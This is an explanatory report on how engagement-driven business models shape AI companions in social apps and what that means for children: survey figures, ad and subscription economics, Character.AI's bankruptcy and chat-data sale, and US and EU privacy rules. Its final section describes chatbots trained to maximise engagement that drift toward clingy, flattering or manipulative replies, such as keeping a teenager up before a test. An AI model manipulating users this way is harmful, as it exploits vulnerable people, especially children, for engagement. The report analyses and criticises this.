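# How engagement-based business models shape AI companions in social apps, and what this means for child safety

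## What AI companions in social apps are and how many children use them

An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. The user types or speaks, and a language model (a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a conversation) replies as a friend, a partner or a fictional character would. Early companions such as Replika were separate apps. Since 2023, big social apps such as Snapchat and Instagram have added chatbots too, so users can now talk to one in the same app they use to message classmates.

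Social apps generally earn more when people stay longer, return more often or reveal more about themselves, and a chatbot that people enjoy talking to can encourage all three. Adults may decide that this is a fair trade, but children are less able to judge it, and many use chatbots before they reach the minimum age in the companies' own terms. Does the way these products make money lead companies to design them against children's interests, and can rules change that? The answer depends on what counts as a companion and how many children use one, and figures from a single survey of American teenagers are as far apart as 72% and 9%.

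### Companion, character and assistant

An AI character is a chatbot with a named persona written by a company or a user. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Meta AI, is a chatbot that a company offers for any task. "Companion" describes a chatbot's purpose, so both characters and assistants can be companions.

Grok, the chatbot linked to the social network X, can be a general assistant, an AI character or a companion. A 15-year-old who asks it to check a chemistry answer is using a general assistant. The Grok app also has personas, including an anime girlfriend and a cursing red panda. SlashGear's *How Is A Social Media Feed Going To Enhance Character.AI?* mentions them as part of a wider move to put companions into social products. Anyone who opens one of these personas is talking to an AI character. If the same teenager returns to the anime girlfriend every night to flirt or complain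 about school, the same software has become a companion.

A child can drift from using a chatbot for schoolwork to asking it for comfort, even when the chatbot has no persona. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), a 15-year-old in Texas says he uses chatbots to write himself practice questions. Before one of his first chemistry tests, he also kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK? Will my GPA still be fine?" He was asking for comfort, though this is a small example and most people would not call ChatGPT his companion.

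Some organisations define companions by their design. *Social AI Companions*, a risk assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, describes them as products built to create emotional attachment and dependency. The institute is the AI research arm of Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group that studies children's media. Regulators can apply a design test more easily than one based on use, because they can examine the product without reading millions of private conversations. But a design test can miss a general assistant that a lonely child treats as a friend.

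### Where the conversations take place

Meta AI is Meta's general assistant, available in Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and a separate Meta AI app. Meta's AI characters are personas with a name, a picture and a manner of speaking. Meta created some of them, and users created others. A conversation with a character looks like any other private message thread.

Snapchat's My AI is a general assistant, but it appears in the list of chats with friends and users can rename it, which makes it somewhat like a character. Grok answers questions on X, often in public replies to posts, while its personas are in the Grok app.

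Character.AI, founded by two Google engineers in 2021, began as a text chat between one user and one character and later added social media features. SlashGear reports that the service has more than 100 million characters, including Egyptian pharaohs, therapists and "toxic girlfriends". In August 2025 the company added Feed, a scrolling page where users publish characters, share excerpts from their private chats with an audience, and have characters talk to each other about a chosen topic. Michael Robb, a researcher who has surveyed teenagers for Common Sense Media, notes in a presentation that the company barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

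Where a child talks to an AI affects which rules apply, because a law or court order has to specify what it covers, such as a type of company, an app or a function inside an app. A limit on what minors may do on Instagram does not necessarily apply to a separate assistant app from the same company. A law on companion chatbots may not cover a general assistant, even if a child uses it as a companion.

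Meta's parental controls had a gap of this kind. In April 2026, the company began showing parents the topics their teenagers had raised with its AI inside its social apps. The separate Meta AI app did not get the same control until October (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). For about six months, a teenager could ask the same question in the separate app, and a parent who had turned on supervision would not have seen the topic.

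### Engagement, retention and age assurance

Engagement is measured use of a product, such as minutes spent, messages sent or days active. SlashGear reports that Character.AI has more than 20 million active users who together spend over 33 million hours a month on it, and that the average active user spends roughly 80 minutes a day. These figures cannot describe the same people, because 33 million hours shared among 20 million users is about 100 minutes a month each. At 80 minutes a day, some 825,000 people would account for the whole total. Either a fairly small group accounts for most of the time, or "active" means something different in each figure.

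Retention is the share of users who are still active after a given time. If 1,000 people try a companion on 1 March and 200 of them are still using it on 31 March, its 30-day retention is 20%. Retention doesn't always rise with time spent. People may play a game for whole weekends and drop it within a month, or open a weather app for ten seconds a day for years.

Age assurance means estimating or checking how old a user is. The weakest method is asking the user to type in a date of birth. Other methods predict age from behaviour, estimate it from a picture of the face or require an identity document. Prediction treats some adults as teenagers and some teenagers as adults. Document checks are harder to cheat, but they require every adult to hand over identity data as well. Meta has been relying more on prediction. Holt (2026), in *Meta is expanding AI age detection for Instagram teen accounts*,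 reported in November that the company would also use the technology more on Facebook and Threads.

Asking users to type in their birth date has not kept younger children from using chatbots. The most popular ones require users to be at least 13, but 36% of American 9-year-olds and 55% of 11-year-olds have used one, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026).

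### How many children use them

The best-known figure comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media report on a nationally representative survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in April and May 2025. The questionnaire first described AI companions as "like digital friends or characters", with Character.AI and Replika as examples. Its definition included ChatGPT or Claude if a teenager used them as companions, but excluded homework helpers. Teenagers then reported how often they interact with AI companions and, separately, how they use or view them.

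*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 about chatbots of every kind and what they had used them for, conducted in September and October 2025. In October, Common Sense Media (2026) published the newest American survey, which covered AI use in free time among 1,211 children aged 9 to 17 and put chatbots and companions in one category. Outside the United States, the largest source is an online Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, described in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). Its results are not figures for minors, because many of the people surveyed were adults.

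The table runs roughly from the broadest question to the narrowest.

| What the respondents reported | Share | Who they were | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI chatbots | 64% | US, 13–17 | McClain and colleagues |
| Have ever used AI in their free time | 65% | US, 9–17 | Common Sense Media |
| Have ever used an AI companion | 72% | US, 13–17 | Robb and Mann |
| Use an AI companion at least a few times a month | 52% | US, 13–17 | Robb and Mann |
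| Have used AI as a companion | 33% | 16 countries, 15–22 | Gault, on Gallup |
| Use companions for any social purpose, including practice and role-play | 33% | US, 13–17 | Robb and Mann |
| Have had casual conversations with a chatbot | 16% | US, 13–17 | McClain and colleagues |
| Have got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% | US, 13–17 | McClain and colleagues |
| Use a companion as a friend or best friend | 9% | US, 13–17 | Robb and Mann |
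| Use a companion for romance or flirting | 8% | US, 13–17 | Robb and Mann |

In the Common Sense survey in spring 2025, 72% of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion, but in Pew's survey that autumn, only 64% said they used chatbots. These figures seem inconsistent because every AI companion is a chatbot. Pew's margin of error is 3.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Many teenagers in the Common Sense survey probably counted any chatbot they had chatted with, regardless of the definition shown on the screen.

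The same survey also asked teenagers how they use or view companions, and 46% chose "as a tool or program", far more than chose any social use. Among those who had used companions, the most common reasons were entertainment (30%) and curiosity about the technology (28%). News coverage left out much of this detail. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) opened with the claim that 72% of American teenagers "use AI for companionship", which the survey did not find.

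The figures for "ever used" and "uses as a friend" differ for two reasons. Teenagers who tried a companion only once still count as having "ever used" one, and that total can only rise over time. To be counted under "uses as a friend", teenagers have to describe the relationship that way, and some who confide in a chatbot every week would not, perhaps out of embarrassment. The 72% is therefore best read as an upper limit on companion use, and probably a loose one. The 9% may well understate the share of children with some emotional tie to a chatbot.

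A survey that avoids both words produced a result in between. In March 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) asked 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 about particular things they had done with AI. Of those who use AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32% of all the children surveyed. A quarter of the children who had done so said they sometimes feel that AI understands them better than most people do. That is about 8% of all the children, close to the 9% who named a companion as a friend a year earlier, although the ages and questions differ.

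The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, got much higher numbers from 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. NPR reports that 90% of them had used a chatbot, and that nearly two-thirds use one for schoolwork and also either as a companion or when they feel stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. That last category is broad enough to include a stressed student who asks for help with homework, which probably explains a good part of the difference.

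*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. This is consistent with the surveys, which count people rather than messages. A teenager who sends a hundred messages about homework and two about a break-up still counts as someone who has talked to AI about their feelings.

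The United States has a little over 20 million people aged 13 to 17, so even 9% of them is close to two million children.

The headline figures don't measure how much of this use happens inside social apps. The nearest evidence is Pew's breakdown by product from the same autumn 2025 survey. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports that 59% of American teenagers used ChatGPT, 20% used Meta AI and 9% used Character.AI. Meta AI thus reached about twice as many teenagers as Character.AI, the best-known companion app, even before Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to minors. However, the 20% covers every use of Meta AI, from homework to emotional support.

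## How companions make money from time, data and subscriptions

A teenager who talks to Meta AI pays nothing, and neither do most users of Character.AI. The companies behind these chatbots pay for every reply, though, because their servers run the language model each time someone sends a message. They can earn that money back by showing ads in the chat, by using what people say there to choose ads elsewhere, or by selling subscriptions. A big social app can also run a chatbot at a loss if it keeps people in the app, where they see ads in their feeds.

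Longer conversations are worth much more under some of these arrangements than under others, and sometimes they cost the company money.

### Ads inside the chat

Advertisers usually pay per thousand views. At $10 per thousand, an app earns one cent each time it shows an ad. Someone who chats for an hour can see about twice as many ads as someone who chats for half an hour, so ad revenue closely tracks time spent chatting.

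Character.AI began showing ads in mid-2025. Ads brought in about $0.5 million in July 2025 and about $2.5 million in August 2026, when they made up almost half of the company's revenue. These figures come from a sworn declaration that its chief executive, Colin Adams, gave to a bankruptcy court, as described by Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*.

Adams also told the court that the service had about 12 million monthly users and active users spent about 120 minutes a day on it on average. Like the lower average that SlashGear reported, this one probably leaves out days when people don't open the app. The ads earned only about 21 cents per monthly user in August 2026.

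Other companies are also bringing advertising to their chatbots. Snap began testing sponsored links in My AI's replies in 2023, and it has told users that it may use their conversations with My AI to personalise ads. In August 2025 Elon Musk told advertisers that X would let them pay to appear in Grok's answers. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads below ChatGPT's answers for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It promised not to show ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be, and to keep ads away from subjects such as mental health. OpenAI also said that it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent, but ads will make that promise harder to keep because the company now earns more from free users who stay longer.

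### Chat content as advertising data

A company can also keep ads out of the chat but use the conversation to choose ads elsewhere in the app. Meta (2025) announced in October that it would do this from 16 December, using both text and voice chats. In its example, a user talks to Meta AI about hiking. Meta infers an interest in hiking, as it would if the user had liked a page about it, and may then show them hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots.

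The change covers more than the user's own messages. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* reports that Facebook's revised privacy policy lets the company collect prompts, the AI's responses, actions the user requested, feedback on the answers, and what other people tell the AI about a user. Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found the same provisions in Instagram's policy. Meta could therefore collect information about a girl who never opens Meta AI if a friend asked it how to make up with her after an argument.

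Meta says it does not use conversations about seven subjects to show ads: religious views, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership. Much of what people tell a companion falls outside this list. A conversation about depression is presumably about health, but it is less clear how Meta would classify one about a break-up or having no friends at a new school. The exclusion covers only ads, and Meta makes no similar promise about the posts and videos it recommends.

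Users can adjust their ad preferences, but Meta's announcement mentions no way to opt out of the use of AI chats altogether. However, people's WhatsApp conversations with Meta AI do not affect what they see on Instagram unless they have added both apps to the same Accounts Center, Meta's tool for linking accounts.

Meta said only that the change would reach "most regions". Press reports at the time named the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea as the exceptions.

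The announcement does not mention under-18s either. Under a separate policy from February 2023, Meta uses only age and location to choose ads for teenagers. If it applies that policy to AI chats, a 15-year-old's conversation about running should not lead to ads for running shoes. It could still lead to more running videos, which keep the teenager in a feed that contains ads. The policy also does not protect a 15-year-old whom Meta believes to be 19.

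Chats are valuable to advertisers because people describe their plans and needs in them. Someone who asks which tent to take to Scotland in May is probably about to buy one, which is harder to infer from a like on a photograph of a tent. The money depends less on how long users chat than on what they reveal. Meta may learn very little from two hours of role-play about dragons, while one sentence about moving house is valuable to a bank, a furniture shop and a broadband company. Meta therefore has a reason to want a chatbot that asks personal questions, as well as one that keeps the conversation going. Roytburg (2025), reporting on the policy for *Fortune*, cited an expert who predicted that companies would design bots to keep people talking, but the policy is not evidence that Meta has done so.

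### Subscriptions and message limits

A subscriber pays the same whether they send ten messages a month or ten thousand. In any month, the company therefore profits most from subscribers who hardly use the product, but it still wants them to use it enough that they don't cancel.

Character.AI's subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million in January 2024 and $2.8 million in August 2026, according to Rijo. The company had about 139,000 paying subscribers in December 2024. If subscribers paid around $10 a month in August 2026, about 280,000 people subscribed, or a little over 2% of monthly users, and the company had to cover the cost of the other 98% in some other way.

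Many chatbot companies limit free use to cap what each free user costs them. A free user gets a certain number of messages, or has to wait longer for replies at busy times, and can pay to remove the restriction. People see the offer just when they want to continue, which with a companion may be halfway through a conversation about something painful. A limit on homework questions is annoying, but a child who thinks of the chatbot as a friend may feel that the friend has been taken away until someone pays.

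Companies can also sell individual items, such as extra features. Character.AI added such in-app purchases in early 2026. Purchases like these suit a company with a small group of very attached users, because no fixed monthly price limits what each user spends.

### Keeping people in the app

Meta AI does not need to make a profit by itself, because feed ads can pay for it if people who come to Instagram to chat then scroll through their feeds. This gives Meta a large advantage over a company that sells only a chatbot. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports the journalist Jason Koebler's argument that Character.AI's costs are typical of AI companies. He sees the difference in funding: OpenAI and Anthropic can keep raising money, and Meta and Google can also subsidise their chatbots with advertising.

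The indirect value of a companion depends on whether chatting adds to the time people spend in the rest of the app or replaces it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a half-hour chat costs three cents to run and that the user then stays to see ten feed ads worth one cent each. The app gains seven cents. If the user would otherwise have spent that half-hour scrolling past 40 ads, the app earns seven cents instead of 40. A social app gains most from a companion that brings people back on days they would have stayed away, or that keeps users who were about to leave for a competitor. Retention and the number of visits therefore matter more to the app than the length of each chat.

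### A worked example

This invented example leaves out salaries, marketing and app store fees. A user chats for 30 minutes a day and sends 60 messages. If each message costs the company $0.0005 to answer, the company spends $0.03 a day on that user.

In the version with ads, the user sees six ads a day at $10 per thousand, which earns the company $0.06, of which $0.03 is profit. If the user chats for twice as long, sees twice as many ads and sends twice as many messages, the profit doubles.

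In the version with a subscription, the user pays $10 a month and costs $0.90, so the company makes $9.10 a month. How much it makes in total depends on how long people stay. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for ten months (one divided by 0.10), which gives a lifetime profit of $91. In general:

lifetime profit = (monthly price − monthly cost) ÷ monthly cancellation rate

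Doubling use raises the monthly cost to $1.80 and lowers the monthly profit to $8.20. Whether the company gains depends on how the extra use affects cancellations.

| Invented case | 30 minutes a day | 60 minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ads: profit per day | $0.03 | $0.06 |
| Subscription: profit per month | $9.10 | $8.20 |
| Subscription: lifetime profit if 10% cancel each month | $91 | $82 |
| Subscription: lifetime profit if heavier use cuts cancellations to 8% | – | $102.50 |

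The extra use pays only if it brings the cancellation rate below about 9%, because $8.20 divided by 0.09 is roughly $91. A subscription company therefore wants people to be attached enough to keep paying, but has no reason to want longer chats for their own sake. It would make more money if it could get the same loyalty from ten minutes of use a day.

This is only slightly reassuring, because users who are attached to a companion often talk to it more, and a company that sees its heaviest users cancel least may decide to encourage heavy use. It can afford to at these prices, since a subscriber would have to chat for about five and a half hours a day before the messages cost the company more than the $10 fee.

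Profit in the version with ads is sensitive to the cost of each message. If each message cost $0.001 instead of $0.0005, the profit would be zero, and at any higher cost the company would lose more money the longer people stayed. Message costs vary a good deal between models and rise as a conversation gets longer, since the model has to process the earlier messages again or keep them in memory.

### Why Character.AI failed

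High engagement did not keep Character.AI out of bankruptcy. The company could report two hours of use a day, which few apps can, but it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions both its trouble making money and the lawsuits over the deaths of minors. The company gave several reasons. Adams blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million and says the company emphasised high development costs.

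Bot Mutiny, relying on 404 Media's reading of the declaration, reports that Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. From January to August 2026, it spent $56.1 million on computing, or about $7 million a month, and another $19.7 million on salaries and benefits. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

Even if the company had earned that much in all eight months, its revenue would have been $42.4 million, almost $14 million less than the computing bill. Computing and salaries alone would have left it losing about $4 million a month. It actually lost $8–9 million a month. Legal costs may explain part of the difference, along with marketing and other expenses, but the company would have lost money even without the legal costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reached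 the same conclusion from the company's own account.

The lawsuits probably mattered more for their effect on investors. A start-up can lose money for years if investors expect it to become profitable, and Character.AI had raised $150 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion. The company needed new money to cover its running costs, but according to Rijo's summary of the declaration, lawsuits and regulators scared investors away.

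Losing teenage users does not seem to have been the main cause. Both subscription and advertising revenue were higher in August 2026 than before the company ended minors' open-ended chats. Both might have grown faster if the teenagers had stayed. But most of the ad business was new, and the company also credited marketing for the rise in subscriptions, so the figures don't show how much revenue the teenagers had brought in.

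Character.AI spent about 58 cents a month on computing per monthly user, compared with 90 cents for the invented user in the worked example. But it earned only 21 cents a month per user from ads and 44 cents from all sources, while the invented user brings in $1.80 from ads. (The invented user comes every day, which many monthly users do not.) With costs above revenue, more conversation meant larger losses unless it also led people to subscribe. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that a companion's computing costs rise with every conversation. A video app pays much less to show the same clip to another viewer.

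Koebler's title overstates his evidence. Character.AI's monthly computing bill fell by about half between 2024 and 2026 while its revenue grew, partly because it stopped building its own models from scratch and adapted freely available ones. The gap between its costs and revenue was closing, but not fast enough. Switching to cheaper models also risks losing the attachment that brought people to the app. 404 Media reported before the bankruptcy that Character.AI had replaced several models that users liked and filled the app with ads, and one user called the new model "lobotomized".

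Extra time spent with a companion is profitable only when it brings in more than it costs. This is easier for a company with cheap models, a developed advertising business or another product that the companion can support. Meta has all three. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that the incentive to increase time spent has gone away in the large social apps, where many more children are likely to encounter a chatbot.

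### What a child is worth to an advertiser

Ads shown to children may sell for less, because children have less money than adults, cannot legally buy some of the products that advertisers most want to sell, and in many places are harder to target. If the price in the worked example were $4 per thousand ads instead of $10, a child would bring in $0.024 a day and cost the company $0.03. The company would lose $0.006 a day on that child, and twice as much if the child chatted for twice as long. It would need $5 per thousand ads to break even.

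A company has reasons beyond ad revenue to keep its youngest users, though it might be glad to see them leave if ads were all that mattered. A 14-year-old who likes an app may still use it at 24 and may bring friends, and a parent may pay for a subscription. A company seeking investors can also point to a larger audience. Current ad revenue doesn't reflect these benefits, so a low ad price for minors is not good evidence that a company has no interest in them.

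Companies also don't know exactly which users are children. State officials say that more than 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21 million American accounts belonged to registered minors. Children who gave a false date of birth to register as adults would have seen the same ads as adults, and advertisers would have paid the same price to reach them.

### What happened to the chats

Character.AI put its app up for sale, along with users' accounts and records of their private conversations. In a separate deal, it had already accepted a $20 million offer from Disney for a licence to some of its technology and intellectual property. That licence excludes the app and the chat histories, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

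Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the first bid for the app, offering $10 million. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the company was set up in Delaware on 13 November 2026, one day before Character.AI named it in court documents. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge let the bid open the auction only on condition that the backer be revealed. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

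According to a press release from California's attorney general, described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the chat data links each conversation to a user's profile and includes risk scores that Character.AI gave to users it had flagged. Some chats were sexually explicit, and in others minors confided in characters that posed as therapists or doctors. These are the states' descriptions, and no court has ruled on them.

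Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale, partly because of its terms. Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, writes for Oregon's justice department that the buyer would not have had to honour users' requests to delete their data. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the $10 million deal put no privacy limits on the buyer. Rijo (2026), in *What the therapist bot heard*, reports that the Consumer Federation of America had warned the judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats.

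Much of the argument was about whether this counted as selling data. The states pointed to Character.AI's privacy policy, which told users that the company did not sell personal information. The company replied that the same policy allowed it to transfer data, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, wanted an independent privacy ombudsman to advise the court. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it.

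Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The Character.AI Team (2026), in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, says that the buyer is not a data buyer and will keep the service running. Adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories will transfer with the service, but under-18s' accounts and associated data will not. The sale still needs court approval, with a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

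Leaving out minors' accounts is a real concession and answers part of the states' objection, but the company can leave out only the accounts it knows belong to minors. A 15-year-old who registered as an adult and was never caught would have their chats transferred. Someone who confided in a chatbot at 16 and has since turned 18 might too, because the account now belongs to an adult. The announcement also leaves open whether Character.AI will delete the minors' data it keeps.

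The sale also includes the company's AI models. If Character.AI trained any of them on children's conversations, excluding the transcripts from the sale would not remove what the models had learned from them. The Consumer Federation raised the possibility of model deletion, an order to destroy models built with improperly obtained data. There is a precedent in a 2022 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It required the company formerly called Weight Watchers to destroy algorithms developed from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

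### Rules on minors' data

The Kurbo case rested on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 law that protects children under 13. It applies to operators of online services directed at children, and to operators of general services who actually know that a particular user is under 13. They must tell parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information.

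COPPA covers the content of chats. Its definition of personal information includes anything a service collects from a child about the child or the parents and combines with an identifier, such as an account name. If a 10-year-old tells a companion that her mother has lost her job, and the company stores the message under her account, that message is personal information. Using it to choose ads without her parents' consent would violate COPPA.

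The FTC amended the COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies now need separate parental consent before passing a child's information to third parties, unless doing so is integral to the service. The FTC said that disclosing it for advertising, for payment or to train AI is not integral. Companies can also no longer keep children's data indefinitely and need a written policy on when they will delete it. For companions, this limit on storage could matter as much as the rule on ads, because years of stored conversations help personalise the product and, as Character.AI's creditors discovered, can be part of what a buyer pays for.

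The separate consent rule covers transfers to other companies. When Meta uses a conversation on Instagram to choose an ad on Facebook, the data stays within Meta, so only the ordinary consent requirement can apply. That requirement applies only if Meta knows the user is under 13 or the service is aimed at children. The apps' terms forbid children under 13, so the companies can argue that they don't know a user is that young, even though many children under 13 use chatbots.

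COPPA does not apply to teenagers aged 13 to 17. The best surveys of companion use cover this age group, which probably also makes up most of Character.AI's 2.1 million registered American minors.

In the European Union, Article 28 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty are under 18. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as a person's interests or behaviour. If Instagram stored a 15-year-old's conversation about football and used it the next day to choose an ad, the ban would apply even with a parent's consent.

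It is less clear how the ban applies inside the chat. If a user asks about football boots and then sees an ad for them, the ad may depend only on the current message, and a company could argue that this is not profiling. The ban applies to online platforms, which the law defines as services that store information for users and spread it to the public. Instagram is plainly one, but a separate app for private conversations with a chatbot may not be, even if it belongs to the same company. Platforms also do not have to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor, so a teenager who has passed for an adult may see the same ads as adults.

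Neither rule stops a company from earning more when a teenager stays longer. A 15-year-old in Spain can still see ads aimed at everyone who opens the app. A 15-year-old in the United States can also see ads based on what she told a chatbot, unless company policy or state law prevents it. Either teenager can also pay for a subscription.

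## How engagement becomes a training target

A social feed can only choose among posts that people have already made, while a chatbot writes new replies for each user. A company that earns more from longer or more frequent chats can therefore train its chatbot to write replies that lead to them. The company chooses a measure to increase, such as chat length, and training makes replies that increase it more common. The chatbot can become clingy or flattering this way without anyone instructing it to.

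### The training loop

Published versions of this process differ in detail, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. The company logs conversations and what users did after each reply, such as writing back, asking for a different reply, tapping a thumbs-up or leaving.
2. It chooses what to count as success, for example another message within ten minutes.
3. It trains a reward model, a second model that reads a conversation and a possible reply and predicts how likely success is.
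4. It uses these scores to pick the best of several drafts, or to train the chatbot so that it writes high-scoring replies more often.
5. It runs an A/B test, in which some randomly chosen users get the new version and others keep the old one.
6. It releases the winner, and conversations with the new version supply the data for the next round.

The company needs a reward model because it can't run a week-long test on every sentence. Engagement can enter the loop in step 2, when the company decides what to reward, or in step 5, when it decides which version won. A company that rewards only accurate answers can still drift towards a more engaging chatbot if it always releases the version that brings more people back.

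The simplest way to use the scores is to write several drafts and send the best one:

y* = argmax R(x, y), where y is one of the drafts y₁, …, y_N

Here x is the conversation so far, R(x, y) is the reward model's score for draft y, and "argmax" means the draft with the highest score.

Suppose a 14-year-old writes at 11 p.m. that she has to sleep because she has a test in the morning. The chatbot drafts two replies. One wishes her good night and good luck. The other says the chatbot will be lonely without her and asks if she wants to hear a secret first. The reward model puts the chance that she writes again within ten minutes at 0.20 for the first reply and 0.55 for the second (both numbers are invented), so the app sends the second. The prediction may well be correct, but the score doesn't reflect her sleep or her test. The second reply is a manipulative farewell, which companies can avoid.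 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one companion app, Flourish, had none.

Repeating the process can turn a rare habit into a common one. Suppose one in ten of the chatbot's drafts is clingy, and the reward model always scores clingy drafts highest. If the app picks the best of four drafts, the chance that at least one is clingy, and so gets shown to the user, is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%. If the company then trains the chatbot to imitate the chosen replies and selects from four drafts again, the share of clingy replies users see rises to 81%. Real training is less exact, and clingy drafts won't always score highest, so the share would grow more slowly.

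### Chai's experiments

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, published an early version of this loop. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, began with a small language model trained further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then trained reward models on millions of logged replies. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing afterwards; in another, if the user didn't press the button for a different reply; and in a third, only if both were true. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

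A 30-day test compared all three with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% gain raises that to 13%. The paper's summary also reports conversations up to 70% longer, but that figure isn't from this test. Here, the version with the best retention lengthened conversations by only 17%. The published text still has an "X" in place of several numbers, so its exact percentages deserve some caution.

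Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk longer and return more often. They treated both as signs of enjoyment, though neither measures whether users are better off. They also collected star ratings for single replies, but 84% of the rated replies got the top score, and training on the ratings lengthened conversations by less than 10%. The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, so a company that sells ads by the view might choose a different reward model from one that sells subscriptions.

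The amount of data mattered more than the size of the reward model. Ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times as large added about 5. This favours companies that already have many conversations, such as the owners of big social apps.

The signal used for training also affects how a chatbot behaves. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) found that rewarding longer conversations tended to produce more controversial and unfriendly messages, presumably because people also reply to messages that annoy them. Rewarding positive sentiment or reactions made such messages less common.

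### Meta's character models

Meta has published a detailed account of this kind of training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web. Meta started from its Llama 3.1 model and built 15 versions, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024.

The stated goal was to improve the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement. Breadth is roughly the average share of days on which people used the characters. Depth is the average amount of use, such as the number of messages sent, among those who used them.

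Most of the reward came from paid annotators, who compared two replies to the same conversation and chose the more engaging one. The reward model learned to give each reply a score, r, that reproduces these choices:

probability that annotators choose A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A scores one point higher. To create training examples, the team had models write several replies to each real user message and kept the highest-scoring reply if its score was high enough. The team also used the scores in reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

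Users' own behaviour played a smaller part. Meta trained models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. It used both predictions to help choose training examples but decided against using them directly in reinforcement learning, partly because users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night. A model trained on thumbs-ups can therefore learn to flatter.

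Meta tested each new version for seven days on randomly chosen users, usually with 10% of traffic in each group. The table shows the results for the eight versions released after launch. Brackets mark changes that could easily be due to chance.

| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | August 2024 | (−0.4%) | (+3.5%) |
| V9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | (+1.4%) |
| V10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% |
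| V11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| V12 | November 2024 | (+0.1%) | −2.9% |
| V13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| V14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| V15 | March 2025 | (+0.4%) | +5.0% |

Nie and colleagues write that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but their figures show this for only six. If every change had lasted and built on the one before, depth would have risen by about 74% and breadth by about 21%. One-week tests can't show whether that happened, because people may use a new version more at first and then lose interest.

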